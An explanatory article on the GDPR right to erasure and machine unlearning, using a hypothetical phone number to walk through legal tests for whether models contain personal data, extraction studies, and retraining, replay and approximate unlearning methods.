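# Machine unlearning and the right to erasure for personal data in generative AI

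## The right to erasure and what training does to personal data

The right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten, lets people have their personal data deleted on certain grounds. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The right is Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted on 27 April 2016 and which has applied since 25 May 2018. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must answer erasure requests.

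Generative AI has made the right to erasure harder to apply. A company that trains a model on text from the web ends up with both a copy of the text and a model shaped by it, and it is unclear how far a deletion request applies to the model. Machine unlearning is the branch of computer science that tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a model after training.

Suppose a woman living in France learns that an AI company holds the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", which it copied from a sports club's web page to train a chatbot. She writes to the company and asks it to delete the sentence from its systems. (The sentence is an example from *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024); the club and the company are invented.)

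### What Article 17 requires

Susan needs a ground. Article 17(1) of the GDPR lists six, and any one of them will do:

- (a) The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- (b) She withdraws her consent, and the company has no other legal basis for the processing.
- (c) She objects under Article 21, and the company has no overriding legitimate grounds. An objection to direct marketing succeeds without that weighing.
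- (d) The company processed the data unlawfully.
- (e) Some other EU or national law obliges the company to erase them.
- (f) The company collected the data when offering an online service to a child.

Consent is unlikely to help her, since a company that gathers pages from the open web has rarely asked for it. Grounds (c) and (d) look more promising, but the company could argue under (c) that its interests outweigh hers and under (d) that it collected the page lawfully.

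If a ground applies, the company must erase the data "without undue delay". Article 17(1) makes no allowance for cost or technical difficulty. Article 17(2) does allow for cost and available technology, but it covers a different duty. When a controller has to erase data it has made public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links to the data and copies of them erased. So if the company had published its training dataset for download, it would have to try to alert the other organisations using it. Article 17(2) would let it cite the cost of alerting them, but not the cost of erasing the data.

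Article 17(3) then takes some processing out of the right altogether, to the extent that the processing is necessary for one of these purposes:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation under EU or national law, or a public task
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics
- legal claims

Only the research exception considers how erasure would affect the controller's project. It applies if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one phone number would hardly do that to a language model. The exception for legal claims might let a company keep chat logs during a lawsuit, but only the logs needed for the lawsuit. National law can narrow the right further. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, points to restrictions in section 60 of the Data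 Protection Act 2018.

Article 12 of the GDPR sets the timetable. The company has one month from receiving Susan's request to tell her what it has done. It can take two further months if the request is complex or if it has many to handle, but it must tell her so, with reasons, within the first month. If it refuses, it must also tell her within that month, give its reasons, and say that she can complain to a supervisory authority (the national data protection regulator) or go to court. The company may ask for proof of identity if it reasonably doubts who she is. It can't charge her unless it can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If it has to erase the data, it must do so "without undue delay", which is a vaguer limit than the one month it has to reply.

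California's deletion right is narrower. According to the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* guide, it covers information that a business collected from the consumer and exempts publicly available information, so a number copied from a club's public web page may well fall outside it. Where the right applies, regulations from the state's privacy agency, CPPA (2026), give the business 45 calendar days to respond, or 90 if it explains the delay. They let the business erase, deidentify or aggregate the information.

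### From a sentence to parameters

If the company had kept Susan's number in a customer database, erasing it would be technically simple. The software could find the row containing the number and delete it without changing any other row. Erasing the number from a training dataset is similar, because the dataset is a huge collection of text that an engineer can search for the digits and then delete the line.

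A model is a different kind of object. It is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters; the language model Llama 3 405B takes its name from its 405 billion of them. Training starts by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. The model receives the beginning of a text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training software then scores the result with a quantity called the loss:

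L(θ) = −Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, xₜ is the token that really came next, and P_θ is the probability the model gave it. Suppose that after "Susan's phone number is" the model gave "555" one chance in a thousand. That token adds about 6.9 to the loss. At one chance in a hundred it would add 4.6. The software works out in which direction to shift each parameter to make the loss smaller, and shifts them all by a small amount:

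θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The gradient ∇L gives the direction of the step, and the learning rate η sets its size. After the step, the model assigns Susan's number a slightly higher probability. Later texts change the same parameters again. In practice, the software averages each step over a batch of many texts, so the effect of Susan's sentence is combined with the effects of other people's before any parameter changes.

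The parameters that now make "555" likely after her name also help the model write other phone numbers and sentences with no numbers in them, so there is no separate row to delete. Bogen and colleagues write that engineers have no way to cleanly identify and delete a single training example from a model's parameters. Removing the sentence from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Engineers can train a new model on the remaining data, but this is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

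The number may still be recoverable. Models memorise part of their training data, which means they retain it closely enough for someone to extract it. The right prompt might therefore make the chatbot complete Susan's sentence correctly, but the company would have to test whether that happens with this particular sentence.

### Where the number may be

The model is only one of the places a search for Susan's number would have to cover.

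| Place | How the number gets there | What deleting it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | The company copies the club's web page for training | Finding the line and dropping it; existing models stay as they are |
| Parameters | Training adjusts them on the sentence | Training a new model without the sentence, or using a method that tries to imitate the result |
| Chat logs | A user types the number, or the chatbot gives it in an answer | Ordinary deletion of a record, once someone has found the conversation |
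| Retrieved web pages | The chatbot searches the web and reads the club's page before it answers | Removing the page from the company's index or stored copies; the club's own page stays online |
| Output filter | The company lists the number in order to block it | Deleting the entry, which also lifts the block |

If a friend asks the chatbot for Susan's number and gets it, it is hard to tell from the outside whether the digits came from the model's parameters or from a page the system had just fetched. Even a perfect repair of the model would not change that page, so Susan may also have to write to the club, which is a separate controller.

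Bogen and colleagues point out that an operator using a filter may have to keep a piece of information to stop the system from showing it. The company could store a scrambled fingerprint of a phone number instead of the digits, but there are so few possible phone numbers that anyone with the fingerprint and the scrambling method could try them all. California's CPPA rules deal with part of this problem by letting a business keep a record of a deletion request to make sure the information stays deleted, but Article 17 has no matching sentence.

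### Observed and latent information, removal and suppression

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the paper that supplied Susan's sentence. A. Feder Cooper and Katherine Lee of the GenLaw Center, a research group on generative AI and law, led it. Its 37 authors include computer scientists and law professors from Stanford, Cornell, Berkeley and elsewhere, and many employees of Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A revised version, listed under Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), appeared in the position paper track of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Companies that build large models benefit from the view that unlearning can't do much, so the paper's scepticism is worth checking against other people's experiments. Its definitions are useful whether or not that scepticism holds up.

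Two of its legal details need correcting. The main text dates the GDPR's adoption to 2018, which is the year the law began to apply; an appendix has the dates right. It also gives California's deadline as 45 business days, extendable to 90. The regulations count calendar days, so a business has a little over six weeks to respond and not nine. (It does have 10 business days to confirm that the request arrived, which may be where the mix-up began.)

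In the paper's terms, observed information is data shown to the model during training. Susan's sentence is observed information, and so is the bare number inside it. Latent information was never in the training data, but someone can derive it from the patterns the model learned. Bogen and colleagues give an example in which a man called Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, according to one training text, and Susan lives in Philadelphia, according to another. A model trained on both may generate the statement that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though no training text contained it. The statement may also be false, since he might join the party by video.

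Suppose Carlos instead asks the company to delete his whereabouts on Thursday. No line in the dataset states them. The company could remove the text about the party, the text about where Susan lives, or both, but each choice would also remove information he didn't ask it to delete. Susan's case is easier, but it also involves latent information. A model that has never seen her sentence has still learned what phone numbers look like, and could produce hers by combining familiar digits. Erasure is harder for a famous person such as Marie Curie, the paper's example of a "higher-order concept", because what a model can write about her draws on so many texts that no short list of sentences would cover it.

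The other distinction is between two ways the company can respond, removal and output suppression. Removal means producing a model that the chosen training data never influenced, or one provably close to it. Output suppression means making the model, or the system around it, less likely to show certain content without removing the data's influence. Retraining without Susan's sentence is removal. Training the existing model further so that it declines to reveal phone numbers, or filtering its output, is suppression. Neither guarantees the other, because the retrained model might still produce the number and the filtered one may still have it in its parameters.

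*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, instead sorts methods by their designers' intent. Its "removal-intended" group includes gradient ascent, which runs the training step described above in reverse to make the unwanted text less likely. The survey also reports recent findings that many of these methods may in practice work like suppression. A person with a legal right to deletion cares about what happened to the data, regardless of what the engineers intended, so the stricter definition, which requires a guarantee, is better for that purpose.

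Machine learning papers commonly assume that Article 17 applies to the trained model as well as the training data. Bogen and colleagues counted 790 preprints on unlearning posted between 2016 and early December 2024, and found that 106 of them mention the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in the abstract alone. In their survey, for example, Ren and colleagues accurately describe Article 17 as a right to have personal data deleted, then conclude that such laws create a growing need for unlearning. They do not argue for the premise this conclusion needs, that a trained model still holds the person's data in the legal sense.

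Lawyers have not settled that step. Bogen and colleagues call the reading "very much up for debate", and add that deleting a whole model at one person's request, when it was also trained on thousands of other people's data, would probably stretch Article 17 too far. Two years later, *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026), a law review article on unlearning and privacy law, still describes the technique as a "site of contestation". If the parameters contain no personal data, Susan's request covers only the dataset, the logs, the stored pages and the filter. If they do contain her number, the duty in Article 17(1) covers the parameters too, and the company will need a defence other than the cost of retraining.

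## Whether a trained model contains personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority (DPA) holds that a language model never contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's supervisory authorities, holds that it depends on the model. California amended its privacy law in 2024 to specify that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) could settle the question for the EU, but it had not ruled on language models when the Hamburg DPA wrote. The EDPB has since had to reason from rulings about other kinds of data.

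### Hamburg's case for "never"

The Hamburg DPA's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) starts its argument with tokens. In the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller lied), the software splits the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training makes "ller" more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort. On this account, the model holds facts about German spelling and usage but not the name itself.

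The legal step depends on the words "relating to" in the definition of personal data. The CJEU has found personal data in IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or to something that person owns. According to the Hamburg DPA, tokens and the links between them don't do that, so an attacker's skill makes no difference. Under this reasoning, Susan could still have her sentence deleted from the training dataset and make claims about the chatbot's outputs, but she couldn't ask for anything concerning the parameters.

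Denmark's authority had assumed much the same in 2023 and compared a model to a statistical report. It accepted that an attack might re-identify people in the training data. Francis, Do and Gray recount in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that it would treat such an attack as a data breach without treating the model as personal data.

The token argument would also apply to a text file, which consists of small codes that mean nothing individually, yet nobody doubts that a file with Susan's number in it contains personal data. The Hamburg DPA answers that a file or an encrypted message can be turned back into the exact original, while no key restores a model's training data. That is true of the dataset as a whole, but Susan is asking about one sentence. A model could retain that sentence even if most of the dataset is lost, just as a heavily compressed photograph may still show a recognisable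 face.

The paper also makes a better argument, based on how hard it is to extract personal data from a model. It concedes that attackers have made fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular task) reproduce training data. But the CJEU disregards ways of identifying someone that are illegal or that take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The Hamburg DPA says that extraction needs rare expertise, a lot of money and access to the original training data to check the results, and might break German law. Some apparent extractions could also be coincidence. These points are reasonable, but the difficulty of extraction could differ from one model to the next, so they can't support a rule for all language models.

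### The EDPB's test

Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether a trained model contains personal data, noting that the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

A model trained on recordings of a person so that it can imitate their voice is clearly not anonymous. The EDPB says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when the model has no such purpose. It directly rejects the Hamburg reasoning about tokens, because in its view information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

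A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both "insignificant" for every person whose data went into training:

- that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model, including by probabilistic means
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

The assessment has to cover all the means the controller or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use. It also has to consider the possibility that the model leaks or that unintended people otherwise gain access to it. A model that only a firm's employees can access may need less testing than one that anybody can download.

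The developer has to supply the evidence. The EDPB gives authorities a list of things to look for, which it describes as neither complete nor compulsory:

- how the developer chose its sources, and what personal data it filtered out before training
- whether it used privacy-preserving training methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the effect of any one person's data
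- what it did to stop the model from giving out personal data in answers
- audits and code reviews showing that the developer built the model as planned
- tests against known attacks, including attempts to make the model repeat training text and to work out whether a given person's data were in the training set
- records of who ran the tests, when, how and with what results, along with the ratio of training data to parameters

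Passing a test only shows resistance to the attack in that test. If the paperwork doesn't convince the authority that the measures worked, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything. (Another part of the Opinion deals with models trained unlawfully.)

The EDPB's Opinion concluded only that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has since put the point more strongly, with CNIL (2025) describing the Opinion as a reminder that the GDPR "often" applies to such models because they memorise. *PANAME* (2025) announces that the CNIL is working with three partners on a tool for carrying out the tests.

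### California and the capacity to output

A simpler rule would be that a model contains whatever personal data it can produce. California came close to enacting this rule. The bill AB 1008 amends the definition of personal information in the state's privacy law, and its June 2024 version covered "the model weights of artificial neural networks" (weights are also called parameters).

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) records the argument over that phrase. The bill's author, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that language models can recite long stretches of their training data and are in effect a form of compression, like a .zip file. She argued that a business that compressed people's details into a model and sold it should face the same law as one that sold a compressed spreadsheet. A coalition of industry associations replied that weights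 are mathematical values from which nobody can extract identifiable data, and that including them would make deletion requests difficult or impossible to handle.

Bauer-Kahan agreed to replace the phrase with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information", and the governor signed the bill on 28 September 2024. The new wording changed what the law covers, although the committee presented it as a clarification, because a system includes the filters and interface around a model. A legislative analysis from that August suggested that a business could comply with a deletion request by filtering outputs, leaving the person's data out of training, or adjusting the model to stop it from giving the information. Francis and colleagues conclude that the law does not necessarily treat the model itself as containing personal information. Bauer-Kahan also dropped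 a clause that would have excluded scraped web pages from the law's exemption for publicly available information.

Read literally, "capable of outputting" is too broad, because a program that prints random ten-digit numbers is capable of outputting Susan's. Legal writers who think models can contain personal data usually add a condition that excludes such cases. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the claim to training data that a model has memorised, and notes that personal data remain personal after publication. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) says that the GDPR's definition can cover memorised information if someone can obtain it through the model's behaviour.

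The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) regards the prompt as the means of identifying the person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether users of a particular application are likely to type such a prompt. Conditions like these bring its view close to the EDPB's.

### Personal for one holder, anonymous for another

The CJEU's judgment in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) gives some support to VISCHER's idea that the answer depends on who is using the model. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular went into resolution in 2017, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told people about Deloitte. The EU's General Court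 annulled that decision, but the CJEU set the General Court's judgment aside and sent the case back.

The court ruled that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone, because a recipient may have no way to identify the people concerned, according to its press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so the relevant test was whether the SRB could identify them at that point. The campaign network EDRi writes in *When data relate to us* that pseudonymised data "are still personal data". Taken as a general statement, this goes further than the ruling.

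The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) turn the ruling into a general method. The EDPB adopted this draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. Under the guidelines, data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what each could realistically do to identify someone. But if an organisation is likely to pass the data to someone who may well be able to identify the people in them, the data become personal for the sender too. A developer that offers its model for download would therefore have trouble relying on its own inability to extract personal data from it.

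The draft also weakens several of the Hamburg DPA's points about effort. The EDPB accepts that people generally obey the law, except where evidence shows that they ignore the prohibition in question. A ban in a contract, such as a chatbot's terms of use, doesn't count as a legal prohibition. The EDPB also warns against relying on an attacker's supposed lack of motive, and expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and faster.

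The Danish comparison with a statistical report is no more convincing, because aggregate figures can reveal an individual's data. In one of the draft's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team earn a combined €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The EDPB puts AI models in the same category, as data aggregated into correlations from which a prompt may extract information about one person.

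The differences between holders matter less for Susan than they did for Deloitte. The EDPB gives a phone number as an example of data that are plainly not anonymous. If the model outputs her number, that number identifies her, so the dispute is over whether anyone can extract it.

### What extraction experiments have found

The EDPB cites two relevant experiments. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 texts with GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, and picked out 1,800 that looked memorised. A check against the training data confirmed that 604 were. Sixteen of those contained the contact details of private individuals, and one contained the usernames of six people from an online conversation that appeared in a single training document. GPT-2 had not been fine-tuned, so the memorisation of personal data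 is not confined to the fine-tuned models that the Hamburg DPA discusses.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. They tested outputs for personal details and found memorised ones in 16.9%. Because they had no access to OpenAI's training data, they checked the results against a very large collection of public web text. Less than a year later, the Hamburg DPA called attacks of this kind disproportionately expensive and impossible to verify without the original data.

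More recent work suggests that a test result may not hold after a model is trained further, so the developer would have to test it again. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues tracked which personal details a model could reproduce as its training went on. Some details that the model did not reproduce soon after training on them became extractable later, when it was trained on similar-looking ones. This accounted for up to a third of the memorisation in their experiments. Adding more people's details to the training data also increased memorisation of other people's details by as much as 7.5 times.

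So the claim that models hold only general patterns is wrong for at least some models. The experiments didn't measure an extraction rate for the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer than GPT-2 and the ChatGPT of 2023. The first two experiments recovered whatever the model happened to reproduce. Extracting a specific piece of data, such as Susan's number, is harder.

### How many attempts count

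A chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a question about Susan's number produces the right digits with probability q. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing the number at least once in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

because (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails.

| Chance per query (q) | After 1,000 queries | After 1,000,000 queries |
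|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 9.5% |

A developer learns very little about whether a model contains personal data from a single query that returns a wrong answer. *Measuring Memorization in Language Models via Probabilistic Extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual single yes-or-no test unreliable and proposes counting a text as extractable if n queries have at least probability p of revealing it.

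The formula has limits. If the company sets the chatbot always to choose the most likely token, repeating a question gives the same answer, although rewording it might give a different one. The company can also restrict how many questions each account may ask. But it can't restrict someone who has downloaded the model, and that person can read off the probability of any particular number without sampling answers.

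The EDPB doesn't give a figure for "insignificant" or say how many attempts to assume, and a figure would mean little without a number of attempts. A short script can send a thousand queries, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance per query could well lead to disclosure. To keep the chance of disclosure below 1% over a thousand attempts, the chance per query (q) would have to be below about one in 100,000. A sensible reading of "means reasonably likely to be used" would include a realistic number of attempts, which would be far higher for a downloadable model than for an internal tool with a query limit.

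### Whether a correct guess is stored data

With enough attempts, though, any model will eventually produce Susan's number. If her area code is known, the remaining seven digits allow ten million possibilities. A model that had never seen her sentence and guessed evenly among them would be right once in ten million queries, as in the last row of the table.

Someone who doesn't already know the number also has to recognise it. At q = 1 in 1,000, a thousand queries would produce it about once, among hundreds of wrong numbers that look just as good. Ten thousand queries would produce it about ten times. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the ten million possibilities, hardly any would turn up more than twice, and Susan's would stand out. (Real models favour some digits over others, so the contrast would be less clean.)

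In its draft guidelines, the EDPB addresses this by considering whether an inference about a person depends on that person's data. "Green is a popular colour" lets someone guess that Connor likes green, but it isn't personal data about Connor. In another example, the EDPB doesn't count it as identification when an analyst infers every employee's salary in a large organisation, gets one right, and can't tell which.

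The draft suggests distinguishing a guess from stored data by making the same inference twice, once from data that include the person's records and once from a version made without them. For a language model, that would mean comparing it with one trained without Susan's sentence. If both models produce her number equally often, the output is a guess, but if the model trained on her sentence produces it ten thousand times as often, that model has retained something. Training a second large model for this comparison is rarely practical, so the draft also lets a developer show that the inference could have come from general knowledge.

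This rule is narrower than the one in the 2024 Opinion, which required a developer to show that no output relates to anyone in the training data. It is also better, because under the Opinion a lucky guess about Susan would count as evidence that the model contains personal data only if her data happened to be in the training set. A correct guess is still personal data once the chatbot produces it, so the company has GDPR duties for the answer even when it has none for the parameters.

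Under the EDPB's approach, a model trained on much of the web is unlikely to qualify as anonymous, because it fails the test if even one person's data can be extracted. The GDPR would then apply to the company's model, but the extractable data might not be Susan's, so the company could accept that its model contains personal data while denying that it contains hers.

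## Whether one person's data can be found and removed from a model

If tests showed that the company's model contains Susan's number, the company would need a way to remove it. Researchers have several methods, some backed by a mathematical proof. The optimists' case is strong if the company planned for deletion before training and knows exactly which text to delete, but much weaker if the company has already trained the model in the ordinary way.

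### Retraining and sharded training

Susan's sentence can't influence a model retrained without it, so researchers judge other unlearning methods against retraining. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the texts, so two models retrained on the same data will differ. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an unlearning method as exact if it is as likely as retraining to produce any given set of parameters.

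To spread the cost of retraining, a company could save up requests and handle them all when it next trains a model from scratch. Experts who met data protection regulators in July 2025 warned that developers may increasingly update an existing model instead of training a new one, and that removing a lot of text at once could make the model worse (Gray and Smith, 2025, *Technologist Roundtable*). They agreed that developers were not yet routinely using retraining or approximate methods to unlearn data. Waiting for the next model would also be hard to reconcile with the requirement to erase data "without undue delay".

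Sharded training makes each deletion cheaper. The developer splits the dataset into S parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their outputs. If S is 20, deleting one example means retraining one model, or 5% of the system. If k requests fall on the parts at random, the expected share that needs retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ

because (1 − 1/S)ᵏ is the chance that a particular part escapes all k requests.

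| Requests handled together (k) | Share of the 20 parts to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Batching 20 requests takes about a third less work than handling them one at a time, which would take as much work as retraining the whole system once. With 100 requests, batching saves almost nothing over full retraining. Google has received an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from search results (quoted in Staufer, 2025, *What Should LLMs Forget?*). At anything near that volume, the company would have to retrain every part of the system each month.

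Each of the 20 models also learns from only a twentieth of the data. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can't convert a finished model to this design.

### Replaying a recorded training run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) keeps a single model and makes its training repeatable. For every small batch of text, the software records which examples the batch contained, the random seed and the learning rate. It also saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. To delete Susan's sentence, the company would go back to the last checkpoint from before the model was trained on it, then repeat the rest of the run with a blank in place of her sentence, giving the blank no weight in the loss.

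Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the examples from a training run of Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, and compared the result with a separate run that had the same examples blanked out. The two models' 2,775,208,960 parameters were all identical. The same was true of a version of Llama 3.2 with about 1.5 billion parameters, after the removal of 400 of its 4,000 training examples.

The method works only if the company has kept the log from the start, still has a checkpoint from before the model trained on the deleted text, and repeats the run with the same software and type of hardware. The experiments covered only extra training given to existing models, and each used a single graphics processor, whereas developers train the largest models on thousands. If Susan's sentence was in the data for a model's original training, replaying a later stage wouldn't remove it.

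Replay can also take nearly as long as retraining. If the deleted examples appear at m random points in a single pass through the data, the company has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, even with perfectly placed checkpoints. That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20. In the Pythia 2.8B experiment, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Replay is shorter when the deleted examples appear near the end of the run. When Abdullah X removed examples from late in a smaller model's run, the replay covered 41% of the steps. Experts at the 2025 meeting suggested that developers could therefore leave the data most likely to attract deletion requests until last.

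The log still lists an identifier for every deleted example. If the company had used Susan's name as the identifier, it would have to erase that log entry too.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model directly. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, credit two groups of researchers, both writing in 2021, with a formal definition based on differential privacy. Let U be the model after unlearning, R a model retrained without the data, and T any set of possible models. In its usual form, the definition requires that

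Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] + δ

and that the same holds with U and R swapped. In words, no outcome may be much more or less likely after unlearning than after retraining. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

Suppose T is the set of models that give Susan's number when someone first asks for it, and retraining has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing such a model. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the chance after unlearning is at most about 1.1 in 1,000. With ε = 5, it could be as high as 148 in 1,000. A company that says its method meets the definition therefore tells Susan very little unless it also gives ε and δ.

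Most methods with this kind of proof were designed for simpler models than today's chatbots. Bogen and colleagues add that the proofs rest on assumptions that may not hold in practice, and that the methods remain very expensive for large generative models. The usual recipe for language models has no such guarantee. It adjusts the parameters to make this quantity small:

J(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + λ L_retain(θ)

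L_forget is the loss on the text to be forgotten, and L_retain is the loss on a sample of other text. Because of the minus sign, making J smaller raises the loss on Susan's sentence. The second term keeps the loss on the other text low, and λ sets how much weight that term gets. The loss on her sentence has no upper limit, so the engineers have to decide when to stop. If they continue too long, the model gets worse at everything else.

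### Results on personal data

Approximate unlearning works very well by the simplest measure, which is to ask the model for the data. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, then tried 19 ways of making it forget personal details from the emails. The table gives the results for three of these methods when they were given 20% of the details to delete. The last two columns show the model's scores on questions about news articles and on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

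| Model | Details given when asked | Details given after further training | News score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 | 52.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 | 52.6 |
| NPO, a more controlled form of gradient ascent | 0.5% | 56.8% | 23.8 | 52.5 |
| RMU, which alters the model's internal representations | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 | 50.5 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 | 55.1 |

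Gradient ascent and NPO almost stopped the model from giving out the details, with little damage to its other knowledge. But a small amount of further training brought back more than half of the details. Far fewer came back after RMU, but the model lost most of its ability to answer questions about the news.

The retrained model also gave 13% of the details after further training. Some email addresses are easy to guess from a name, and Llama may have seen the emails in its original training, since they have been public for years. The fairest comparison is between NPO and the retrained model, because both had the same amount of further training, while the gradient ascent and RMU models had more. The NPO model gave 57% of the details, compared with the retrained model's 13%, which suggests that NPO left much of the information in place.

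The methods were also poorly targeted. After gradient ascent, the model gave out details that were not listed for deletion just as rarely as those that were. Chen and colleagues attribute this to similar examples pushing the parameters in similar directions. If Susan's request also stopped the model from answering questions about thousands of other people, it would be hard to call the result removal of her data.

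Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, until the models could reproduce every detail, then applied five unlearning methods. With one method, the model answered questions about the deleted postcodes with nonsense, yet an inspection of its internal probabilities recovered about 97% of them. That figure is imprecise, because the score counts matching characters and the postcode test covered five people. Still, the same inspection recovered no additional postcode data from a model that had never seen the deleted details. The settings that best resisted recovery also tended to do the most damage to the model's other abilities.

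Companies often compress a model before releasing it by storing each parameter less precisely. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that this compression can restore 80% or more of supposedly forgotten knowledge. The danger looks smaller for personal data, because Hu and colleagues recovered little through compression alone. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also resisted this fairly well on news and books. After compression, its score for word-for-word recall of the forgotten text rose from 1.1 to 5.8 on news and hardly changed on books. A company should still test the compressed model, because people will use that version.

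### Problems with the tests

Recovering data from a model after unlearning doesn't always prove that the unlearning failed. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors. It then did better on questions about other invented authors, whom it had never read about. The questions evidently contained patterns that helped it guess, so a test that retrains a model in this way may teach it the answers. In another common test, researchers add text to their questions that is long enough to hold most of the answers. Feng and colleagues also found that results changed with the format of the questions, and concluded that current evaluations can overstate or understate the success of unlearning.

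These criticisms weaken any recovery figure that lacks a comparison with a retrained model. They apply less to the two studies of personal data above, both of which included that comparison. A postcode is also harder to guess than the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options.

A more serious problem is that most of the people in these tests are invented. Hu and colleagues made up their 400, and *UnPII* (2026), which proposes forgetting the riskiest details first, uses 1,700 synthetic items of personal data. *PPU-Bench* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for models that handle images and text also insert invented facts and then try to remove them. It instead uses facts about public figures that the models had already learned. Inventing people protects privacy and lets researchers know exactly what the model was trained on about them. But a model that has just memorized 400 profiles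 is a poor substitute for one trained on Susan's sentence once, among billions of others. Her number might be easier or harder to remove, and these experiments can't show which.

### Finding every mention of one person

Every method so far starts with a list of what to delete. Susan's request makes this unusually easy because she supplied the exact sentence. But another website may have copied the club's page, and a search for "555-123-4567" would miss "(555) 123 4567". If there are 20 copies and a search has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, it has only a 36% chance of finding them all. The new model would learn from her number again if the search missed even one copy.

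Copies also increase the computation needed for deletion. If ten copies were scattered at random across a system split into 20 shards, about 40% of the shards would contain at least one on average. Replaying training from the first of ten randomly placed copies would mean repeating about 91% of the run on average.

A request to delete everything about Susan would be far harder. Web text isn't organised by person, and many people share her first name or her full name. A text that mentions "the club treasurer" may be about her without naming her. Gray and Smith report that developers can train software to search for such material, but that doing so for every request could be too costly. More thorough searches would also require the company to learn more about Susan.

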